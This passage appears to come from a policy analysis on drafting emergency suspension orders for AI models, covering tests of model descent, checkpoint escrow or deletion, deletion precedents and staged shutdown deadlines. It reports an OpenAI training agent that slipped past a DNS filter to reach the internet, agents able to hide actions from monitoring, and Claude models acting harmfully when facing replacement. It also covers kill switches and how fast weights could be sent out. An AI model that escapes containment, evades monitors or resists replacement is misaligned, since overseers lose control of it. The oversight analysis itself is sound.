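Good records of each model's parent would make much of this testing unnecessary, but Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a parent, and nobody verifies what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million repositories there as of July 2026 and cite an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of models state no parent. If that share still holds, an order suspending every model without a stated parent would take down more than 1.7 million repositories.

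Even careful developers can document a model incorrectly. While testing their method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that a model widely used in research had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

Digital signatures can make records harder to fake. A developer signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. But a signature does not show what the model was made from. Someone could fine-tune the invented smaller model, sign the result and call it original work.

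A registry could also require a signed statement giving the hashes of each new model and its parent. Officials could then trace the chain from the smaller model to every honestly declared derivative within minutes. They would still need tests to find derivatives that were not honestly declared, but a false signed statement would give them a clear violation to punish. Registration should be quick and free, or hobbyists will publish elsewhere.

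### What a result can justify

A positive result from a query test alone should count only as a lead. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models sometimes behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. A negative result is also weak evidence, since the host could have altered the model's answers.

A short hold is reasonable once different kinds of evidence agree, because waiting could leave a dangerous service running. A final order should be based on the model's files. An exact hash match is enough by itself. If the hashes don't match exactly, officials should compare the weights and let the host reply.

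They should also publish the test's results for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until they saw that unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

The clause on evidence might read:

A result from querying a service is grounds to investigate its host but not, by itself, to suspend a model. If a document, a witness or a different kind of test supports the result, the Secretary may order the host to stop serving the model for up to 72 hours. During that time, the host must preserve the model's files, give inspectors a copy and let them check that the service runs those files. If the host withholds the files, the order stays in force until it provides them.

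The Secretary may make the suspension final only if a file's hash appears in Annex A or a comparison of weights shows that the model descends from a covered model. The host must have a chance to reply first. Every order must state which tests officials used, the false alarm rate of each test and the number of models searched. A missing entry in a registry or on a hub is not evidence of descent.

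## Ordering checkpoints kept, locked away or deleted

When P1 takes back its accelerators, its part of the run stops, and the contents of the chips' memory are lost when the power goes off. But the model's checkpoints remain on storage systems at P1, at P2 and in the developer's own building. Anyone who can open one can run the half-trained model or finish training it, so a suspension order has to specify what happens to these files.

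### What a checkpoint contains

A typical checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight itself. Four hold a more exact copy, because many adjustments are too small to register at 16 bits. The other eight hold two running averages of recent gradients, which the software uses to decide how far to move the weight next time. For the invented model, this gives:

10¹² parameters × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 terabytes (TB)

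The checkpoint also records some settings and how much of the training data the run has used, but these add very little.

Running the model requires only the 2 TB of weights, which fit on one portable drive. The other 12 TB make it easier to resume training. Without them, the software has to rebuild its averages, and training may go badly for a while. But the developer still keeps most of the benefit of 20 days of computing, worth $58 million at $2 per accelerator-hour. An engineer could therefore strip a checkpoint down to its weights and argue that an order about "checkpoints" no longer applied. The order should cover "any file that contains the run's weights".

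The developer may have many such files. If it saves a checkpoint every six hours and keeps them all, it has 80 by day 20, totaling 1,120 TB. Storage systems often make their own backups, and the staff who test the model may have copies too.

The clause for a listed company lets anyone keep storing the developer's data, but it doesn't stop the developer from downloading the checkpoints. Copying a full checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes slightly more than three hours.

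### Five ways to treat the files

| Option | What it protects | Main risks | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the files with the developer | The developer's investment and its safety research | The developer resumes the run in secret or sends a copy abroad | Immediate |
| Freeze the files where they are | Evidence and the investment | Copies exist elsewhere, and nobody can study the model | Within hours |
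| Put them in escrow with a split key | Evidence and the investment, against misuse by either side | The custodian loses the files, or somebody has kept another copy | Within days |
| Give them to the government | Evidence, when the developer won't cooperate | Officials use the model themselves or fail to guard it | Good, if officials keep the files intact |
| Delete them | The public, if no other copy exists | The order was a mistake, or investigators needed the files | None |

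P1 can freeze files quickly by withdrawing the developer's access and turning on a write-once setting, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The developer controls the storage in its own cluster, so inspectors would have to seal or remove the drives there.

Escrow means that an independent custodian holds the files until agreed conditions are met. To keep the custodian from using the model, somebody can encrypt the files and split the key among several parties. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, whoever splits it picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three parties one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one party alone learns nothing about the key, because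 lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. In practice, the method uses far longer keys and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

The key to an encrypted checkpoint can be split among the developer, the custodian and a court so that any two of them can open it together but none can open it alone. The court and the custodian can then let inspectors in if the developer refuses, and the checkpoint can still be opened if one share is lost. Splitting the key doesn't protect any unencrypted copy an employee may have kept.

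Government custody makes the most sense when the developer has already lied to inspectors. But a government that suspends a model for being good at breaking into computers may decide to use the model itself. The order should therefore allow access only to named inspectors running named tests.

### American orders to delete models

The US government has previously ordered companies to delete models for privacy reasons. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' pictures to train facial recognition without proper permission. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with this data, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The words "in part" are worth copying because they cover a model trained on the pictures at only one stage.

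The order also let Everalbum keep material that a court or another law required it to keep, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and which requirement applied. Within 30 days after that requirement ended, Everalbum had to swear that it had deleted the material.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models built with the data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not identified any such model or alleged that one existed. A company with no models to delete can truthfully swear that it has deleted them all, so officials need an inventory first if they are to learn anything from the statement.

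The law firm Mintz (2024) also lists settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same. It had 45 days to delete its own copies of the photos and videos, and 60 days to find everyone who had received them and tell them to delete theirs, according to HIPAA Journal. The settlement also barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, so it couldn't just build a replacement. A developer ordered to delete a checkpoint could train the model again unless the order also banned the training.

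The FTC's *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection*, a list of achievements up to January 2025, mentions "multiple actions requiring deletion of algorithmic work product". The agency has since become more reluctant to order deletion. Its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, over photos passed to the AI company Clarifai, required no deletion. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of the "more extreme measures", though he kept it as an option (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

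Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data anyway, including 3 million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The company did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so models trained on them could have been in use for years before the company deleted them.

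These cases are weak authority for forcing a developer to delete a model, because the companies agreed to the orders. Everalbum expressly waived its right to challenge its order in court. A developer with a $58 million checkpoint would probably contest such an order, and a judge would then have to decide questions the settlements left open.

### European powers over unlawfully trained models

European authorities can order a company to erase personal data that it has used unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, said in a December 2024 opinion that they could also order a company to erase a whole training dataset or the model itself, if lesser measures were not possible and erasure was proportionate.

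It can be hard to decide whether the training was unlawful. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, explain when a private company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to scrape personal data. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Careful regulators could weigh those interests differently.

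The guidelines also recommend steps to take before training, such as excluding certain websites, filtering out sensitive material and replacing real data with synthetic data. Keeping data out takes much less work than removing it later, because training mixes all the data into the same weights. Removing one person's photographs after training may mean retraining the model without them.

Deletion is a natural final remedy in these privacy orders because the regulator wants to take away what the company gained from misusing data. An emergency suspension order has a different purpose and is issued before anyone has established the facts, so an irreversible step like deletion is a poor fit.

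### The cost of keeping OpenAI's logs

Preservation also has drawbacks, as OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times shows. The Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked instead about segregating data (Wang 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). But on 13 May 2025 she ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. OpenAI called this "unduly burdensome" for a service with 300 million weekly users and said it would take "months of engineering time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*.

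The order's scope soon narrowed. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts already prevented OpenAI from keeping their data. The company stored the remaining data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open it. Wang assured users that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025), but she had set no end date. A district judge upheld the order in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

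The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended, by agreement, OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI had to retain what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), recommends ending open-ended duties this way, with narrower groups of data, geographic exclusions and an expiry date.

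OpenAI gave some specific figures for the burden, though it had an interest in making it sound heavy. It estimated that preparing 20 million stored logs for the publishers would take about 12 weeks, and 120 million about 36 weeks, according to The Decoder. It also warned that keeping deleted chats for longer created a risk of data breaches. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

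A checkpoint is much easier to keep because it is one file that nobody has to sort, and it doesn't hold a separate record for each of 300 million people. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the invented developer's latest checkpoint costs $280 a month. Either guarding it properly or having it stolen would cost far more.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Investigators have a strong reason to keep the weights. If officials stopped the run because a test suggested that the model was hiding an ability, they can repeat the test only while the weights exist. With the earlier checkpoints, they can also test the model as it was on days 5, 10 and 15 and find out when the ability appeared. Training records and old test results are useful, but nobody can run new tests on them.

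The order may also be wrong, and although an agency can withdraw it in a day, it can't restore deleted weights. If the checkpoints survive, the developer can reload the latest one and finish in 19 days. Otherwise it has to start again, which takes 39 days and costs $111 million. In December 2025, for example, the FTC cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. It concluded that its original complaint had not met the law's requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

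Deletion also raises a problem in property law. After the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether forced deletion destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only a particular use of them. Either way, a developer forced to delete a checkpoint would still own its code and training methods but lose the result of $58 million worth of computing. American courts might not award compensation, given the *AmeriSource* ruling on seized medicines, so a law that allows deletion should specify who pays.

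The case for deletion depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do. If a thief with the weights could cause $100 billion in damage, and counting only the $58 million of computing that deletion would lose, deletion is the better choice when the chance of theft is more than about 1 in 1,700. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and no custodian could honestly promise to keep it well below 1 in 1,700 against a determined foreign intelligence service. The model itself may also threaten the security of the stored weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order, counts a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control.

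It may well be right to delete a model that could help someone start an epidemic, once investigators have finished. Deletion makes little sense for the hypothetical developer's smaller public model, because thousands of other copies could survive.

Some developers have promised not to delete. In November 2025 Anthropic undertook to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons to be careful about retiring models:

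- Some Claude models have taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model, even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

Anthropic calls the last reason the most speculative. It interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment for going beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

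The promise covers storing the model but doesn't guarantee that anyone will run it, so a freeze or escrow is compatible with it, but deletion is not. If models do have interests of this kind, a stored model can still be restarted later, and storage costs very little. This is a good reason to choose storage when the other arguments are close, but it is too uncertain to outweigh a serious danger to people. The invented developer's unfinished model would probably fall outside such a promise anyway, because nobody has released it or put it to significant use.

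### Checking that a file is gone

An inspector can see that a file has disappeared from a particular disk. No inspection can show that nobody has another copy.

The FTC relied mainly on the company's word. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, covered the deletions in one sentence of its compliance report, saying that it had submitted the required statements on time. Mintz treats this report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is decent evidence, since lying in a sworn statement is a crime. The FTC could also demand records within ten days and interview employees who agreed to talk. But the order did not require an independent expert to inspect the company's storage.

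An auditor of the invented run could do much more. The training software logs the time it saves each checkpoint, and there should be 80 checkpoints by day 20. If the developer lists 78, it has to account for the other two. The auditor can also compare the list with storage bills and backup records from P1 and P2. These checks work well for full checkpoints but poorly for compressed weights, because at 4 bits per parameter the whole model takes up only 0.5 TB, less than 0.05% of the 1,120 TB in storage.

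Network records can reveal a stolen copy of the weights if the auditor checks where the data went. If the three sites exchange uncompressed updates at 16 bits per parameter, each update is 2 TB, the same size as the weights. A stolen copy could therefore look like a routine exchange, except that it went to an address outside the run.

Encryption offers stronger proof of deletion. If the developer encrypts every checkpoint from the first day and keeps the key in a tamper-resistant device, an auditor can watch the key being destroyed, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including forgotten backups. The method fails if somebody has already copied the key or saved an unencrypted file, so a law would have to require encryption before any emergency.

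Officials should also keep a small sample of the weights when they delete the rest. For a model with a trillion weights, keeping one in a million leaves 1 million numbers, too few to run the model. At 2 bytes each, they take up 2 megabytes. If officials later find a model they suspect was copied from the deleted one, they can calculate the cosine similarity between the sample and the weights at the same positions in the suspect model. Rearranging the hidden units would defeat this check, but a careless thief might not do so.

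### A clause for the checkpoints

Escrow is the best default for the invented run. The developer can't open the checkpoints alone, so it can't quietly resume from them, but it gets its work back if the order proves mistaken. The clause requires copies of the latest checkpoint and up to five earlier ones in each of two buildings, in case of fire. The copies take up at most 168 TB, which would cost $3,360 a month at the same storage price.

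Deciding what happens if officials miss the review date is harder. Automatic return could hand back a dangerous model because of a clerical error, but automatic renewal would let officials hold the files forever by doing nothing. The clause sends the question to a court instead:

"From 18:00 on 1 March, nobody who knows of this order may run, copy, move, change or delete any file containing the run's weights, except as this order allows. By 18:00 on 2 March, the developer, P1 and P2 must each give the Secretary a sworn list of every such file they hold, including backups and compressed copies, giving each file's size, location and hash.

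By 8 March the custodian named in Annex A must encrypt the latest checkpoint and up to five earlier ones that inspectors choose, and store one set in each of two separate buildings. It must split the key so that any two of the developer, the custodian and the court can open the files together, and must not keep the whole key. Once inspectors confirm that both sets are complete, the developer, P1 and P2 must erase all their other copies and let an auditor check their storage, backup and network records. Inspectors may test the model only on machines with no outside connection. The government must pay the custodian.

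By 15 April the Secretary must either return the files or give written reasons for keeping them for up to 60 more days. If the Secretary does neither, the court must hear the developer within seven days and decide. The custodian may delete the files only if the court finds, after hearing the developer, that no safe way of keeping them exists. If the custodian deletes them, the government must pay for the computing that produced them, unless the court finds that the developer broke the law in training the model. The custodian must keep the sample of weights described in Annex B.

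## Setting the deadline and confirming the stop

If officials deliver an order at 17:30 and it takes effect at 18:00, the hypothetical developer and its providers have half an hour to comply. They first have to receive the order, understand it and find the right machines. Switching the machines off takes very little of that time.

### Seven stages of compliance

An authorised person receives the order, lawyers work out what it covers, and engineers find the target. The company then warns anyone who depends on it, saves the state of the work, halts it and confirms that it has stopped. The minutes below are rough estimates for a company that has someone on duty but has never rehearsed a suspension.

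| Stage | Developer's account at P1 | Developer's own cluster | Training run at three sites | Earlier model on three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Legal reading | 45 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Finding the target | 15 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Warning dependants | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Saving state | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Halting | 5 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total to the halt** | **88** | **68** | **119** | **225** |
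| Confirming | A few hours | A few hours | A day or more | Days, and never for downloaded copies |

Of the 119 minutes needed to stop the run, saving and halting take 4, while legal review and finding the target take 105. Lawyers can review an order against an account fairly quickly because it names a customer. An order against a run raises harder questions, such as whether an experiment that started from the day-10 checkpoint is part of the run. The order against the earlier model takes longest because the model has several versions and many customers.

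Hard cases take far longer. P1 might need days to find accelerators that the developer rents through a reseller, and testing the 400 known fine-tunes takes ten days.

If the deadline is shorter than the time needed to find the target, the addressee will probably stop more computing than necessary, as Anthropic did in June when it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

With a training run, the company can pause first and do the legal review afterwards. The 60,000 accelerators cost $120,000 an hour at $2 per accelerator-hour, so a mistaken two-hour pause wastes $240,000, and nobody outside the company loses a service. Pausing the earlier model before that review is harder to justify, because a hospital may be using it.

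### How fast OpenAI stopped its own models

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. It chose the terms itself and had no order to interpret, so it probably stopped faster than a company would under a government order.

The first pause followed the July breach of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped inference with its most advanced models in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the other jobs one at a time. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

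Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. The technology site TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began or when its normal pace would return, so "two weeks" describes only part of the slowdown.

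In the August announcement, OpenAI also set time limits for responding to future incidents. Detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this monitoring detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 more minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. These limits don't help with conduct that the monitoring misses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers.

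On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter for domain-name lookups and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

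OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the pause on 25 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model involved will not resume training and that OpenAI plans a fresh run instead. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI still released a new model four days after the announcement, and that this model was itself classed as critical for cybersecurity.

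OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments and had fixed the flaws they found. It also barred internet access during training. The pause lasted 11 days from the end of the affected run, or six from the announcement.

"Our most capable models" would be too vague for a suspension order, because the developer would decide which models qualified. The condition for restarting also needs care. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, but nobody else can check OpenAI's confidence. The incident report's condition was better because it required OpenAI to validate the fix and attack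 the system again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days after the pause was announced, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An order could make that documentation a condition of restarting, provided somebody outside the company reads it.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster switch, a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research machines and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission. Once Control Room has marked a job as stopped, the job's next request fails. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of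 earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks or somebody tampers with it, requests fail by default.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job, so the switch would have helped in September only if somebody had used it promptly. The switch works by cutting off inference. Reinforcement learning soon runs out of material without it, because it needs a steady supply of attempts from the model. Pre-training uses existing text, so blocking the model's output might not stop it. The invented developer would therefore need a second switch for jobs that update the weights.

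Stan also cites experts who doubt that a single switch is enough, because large models run across data centres built to avoid single points of failure. The same article describes an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 18 September. It directs the state to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks that it works. The checks may prove more valuable than the switch, since a drill before 20 September might have shown OpenAI that its automatic stop would fail.

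### Deadlines in other law

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives online platforms one hour to remove a post once they receive an order. Each order gives the exact web address, so the platform hardly has to search. Platforms must set up a contact point for orders, and an authority must normally explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before first sending it an order. The hour does not run while the platform faces a technical obstacle that it did not cause, or while it waits for officials to correct an obvious error. The platform also keeps the removed post for six months so it can restore the post if a challenge succeeds.

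A list of P1's 3,750 nodes is about as precise as a web address, while "the 1-trillion-parameter run" is less precise. A one-hour deadline is therefore realistic for P1 if the order names the customer or the nodes. Giving the developer 12 hours' warning would be a mistake, but officials could explain the procedure to every large developer and provider long before an emergency.

Under US sanctions, companies must freeze a listed party's property as soon as the listing takes effect, then report it to Treasury within ten business days. This schedule assumes that companies already screen their customers and that a frozen asset is safe to leave in place. The second assumption holds for money in a blocked bank account, but a model keeps running until someone stops it.

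The US Treasury uses licences to deal with businesses that depend on a company it sanctions. When it sanctioned Rusal on 6 April 2018, its first licence for winding down existing business ran until 5 June. A similar 60 days would be reasonable for a company that had built its product on the invented developer's earlier model. But allowing 60 days would defeat an order against the training run, which on day 20 needs only 19 more days to finish.

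The Pentagon allowed itself even longer, up to six months, to replace Anthropic's products after deciding in February 2026 to stop using them in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The decision applied to users who had the software built into their systems, and a sudden stop could have interrupted their work. The long deadline also suggests that the Pentagon did not consider the products an immediate danger.

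The AI Kill Switch Act would require compliance "as soon as practicable", which avoids an impossible deadline but leaves room for dispute over what was practicable. A drafter could keep that phrase for the general duty and add a fixed maximum time for each stage.

### What the run loses by stopping quickly

Saving the hypothetical model's 14 TB checkpoint takes 140 seconds if storage can write 100 GB a second. At a tenth of that speed, it takes 23 minutes, which is most of a half-hour deadline.

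The developer can also halt without saving. It keeps one checkpoint every six hours, but suppose the software also writes a temporary one every 30 minutes. Stopping for 140 seconds each time would take up nearly 8 percent of the run's time, so the software copies the state into the servers' ordinary memory and writes it to storage in the background. An immediate halt then loses at most half an hour of work on 60,000 accelerators, which is 30,000 accelerator-hours, or $60,000.

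If the developer has only its six-hourly checkpoints, it could lose up to $720,000 of computing, which is still small compared with the $58 million done by day 20. P1 should withdraw on schedule even if the developer says it is still saving.

A slow halt also advances the run very little, by about 0.1 percent for each extra hour. The greater risk is again that a copy of the weights gets out. At 10 gigabits a second, transferring the weights takes only 27 minutes, so a developer that receives the order at 17:30 could send them abroad and still stop the run by 18:00.

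The earliest deadline should therefore apply to outside connections. If the sites close them within ten minutes, a link of that speed can send out only 0.75 TB, a little over a third of the weights. But a copy already compressed to 0.5 TB would take less than seven minutes. Officials who expect the developer to try sending one should have P1 and P2 close the connections before it learns of the order, and send inspectors to the developer's own building at the same moment.

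### How to confirm the stop

P1's own records are the quickest evidence of the stop. Soon after 18:00, they should show that none of the 3,750 nodes is still assigned to the developer. Providers already need such records for billing, and many also monitor their machines closely. CoreWeave, for example, monitors every node continuously and automatically replaces unhealthy ones. An automatic system might mistake a withdrawn node for a broken one and give the developer another, so P1 should close the developer's access before withdrawing the nodes. P1's records still won't reveal anything the developer rents elsewhere or under another name.

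The developer's logs are weaker evidence, partly because the developer has an interest in what they show. A capable model might also interfere with the logs. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

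Power meters are a mature technology and harder to fool. The developer's accelerators at P1 draw about 42 MW of the site's 140 MW. If they use a quarter as much when idle, the site's demand should fall by a little over 30 MW. But the site's operator will soon want to rent the machines to another customer, and demand will then rise again without a breach of the order.

Meters are more useful at the developer's own cluster, where power use should fall from 14 MW to what the storage, cooling and security systems need. A utility's meter does not register power from backup generators, so inspectors also need readings from inside the building. Two servers running the model would use only 22 kW, which nobody would notice.

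Network records show whether the sites are still exchanging updates. Providers can already collect these records, but using them to recognise training is experimental. An hour without an exchange proves little, since a run that uses DiLoCo might exchange updates only every 106 minutes. A site that kept training its copy of the model alone would exchange no updates.

Inspectors can check the machines directly, with no new technology. At 20 seconds a node, one person would need 21 hours to check all 3,750, but only an hour and 40 minutes to check a random sample of 300. If 38 nodes, about 1 percent of the total, were still running, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. Finding none running would therefore be good evidence that large-scale training has stopped. It would be poor evidence that nobody is running the model, because the model fits on two nodes and the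 sample would have only a 15 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Inspectors might eventually use signed reports from chips to check machines they cannot reach. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can already sign a statement of their identity and firmware that someone can check remotely. But the statement shows only that the chip is genuine and its firmware is approved. To confirm that the chip had been idle, an inspector would need a signed running count of its operations, and would compare the count at 18:00 with the count the next day.

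No order in 2026 should depend on that method, because it would first need new firmware and serious testing against tampering. A missing report also wouldn't confirm that a chip had been switched off, because a chip that somebody has moved to another building sends no report either.

For P1, the best option now is probably to combine its node records with a random inspection. At the developer's own cluster, inspectors can read the meters and put numbered seals on the power switches, then return unannounced to check whether anyone has broken the seals.

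### A staged deadline

The clause sets the shortest limit for closing connections and leaves legal arguments until after the halt. It also gives P1 and P2 a quick way to correct a mistaken order. The developer does not get the same right, because it could use a missed reply to restart the run:

"Officials must deliver this order at 17:30 on 1 March to the contacts that the developer, P1 and P2 have registered, and hand a copy to the staff at the developer's own cluster. The deadlines apply even if an addressee is still taking legal advice.

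By 17:40 each addressee must close every connection between the developer's accelerators or storage and any outside address, except connections that inspectors need. By 18:00 each addressee must halt its part of the run. The developer may save one checkpoint first, but P1 and P2 must not wait for it.

By 20:00 each addressee must give the Secretary a signed statement of when its part of the run stopped, with its node records and power readings for the previous 24 hours. By 18:00 on 2 March inspectors must check a random sample of at least 300 nodes at each site. They may return without notice while this order lasts.

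If a technical problem prevents an addressee from halting the run by 18:00, it must say so before then and disconnect the run's nodes from power. If P1 or P2 reports that this order names the wrong customer or machines, that addressee must still pause the named machines, but may restart them if the Secretary has not replied within two hours.

If the Secretary also suspends the developer's earlier model, hospitals, emergency services and other essential users on the Secretary's list may keep using it until 18:00 on 4 March. The developer must warn them by 20:00 on 1 March.
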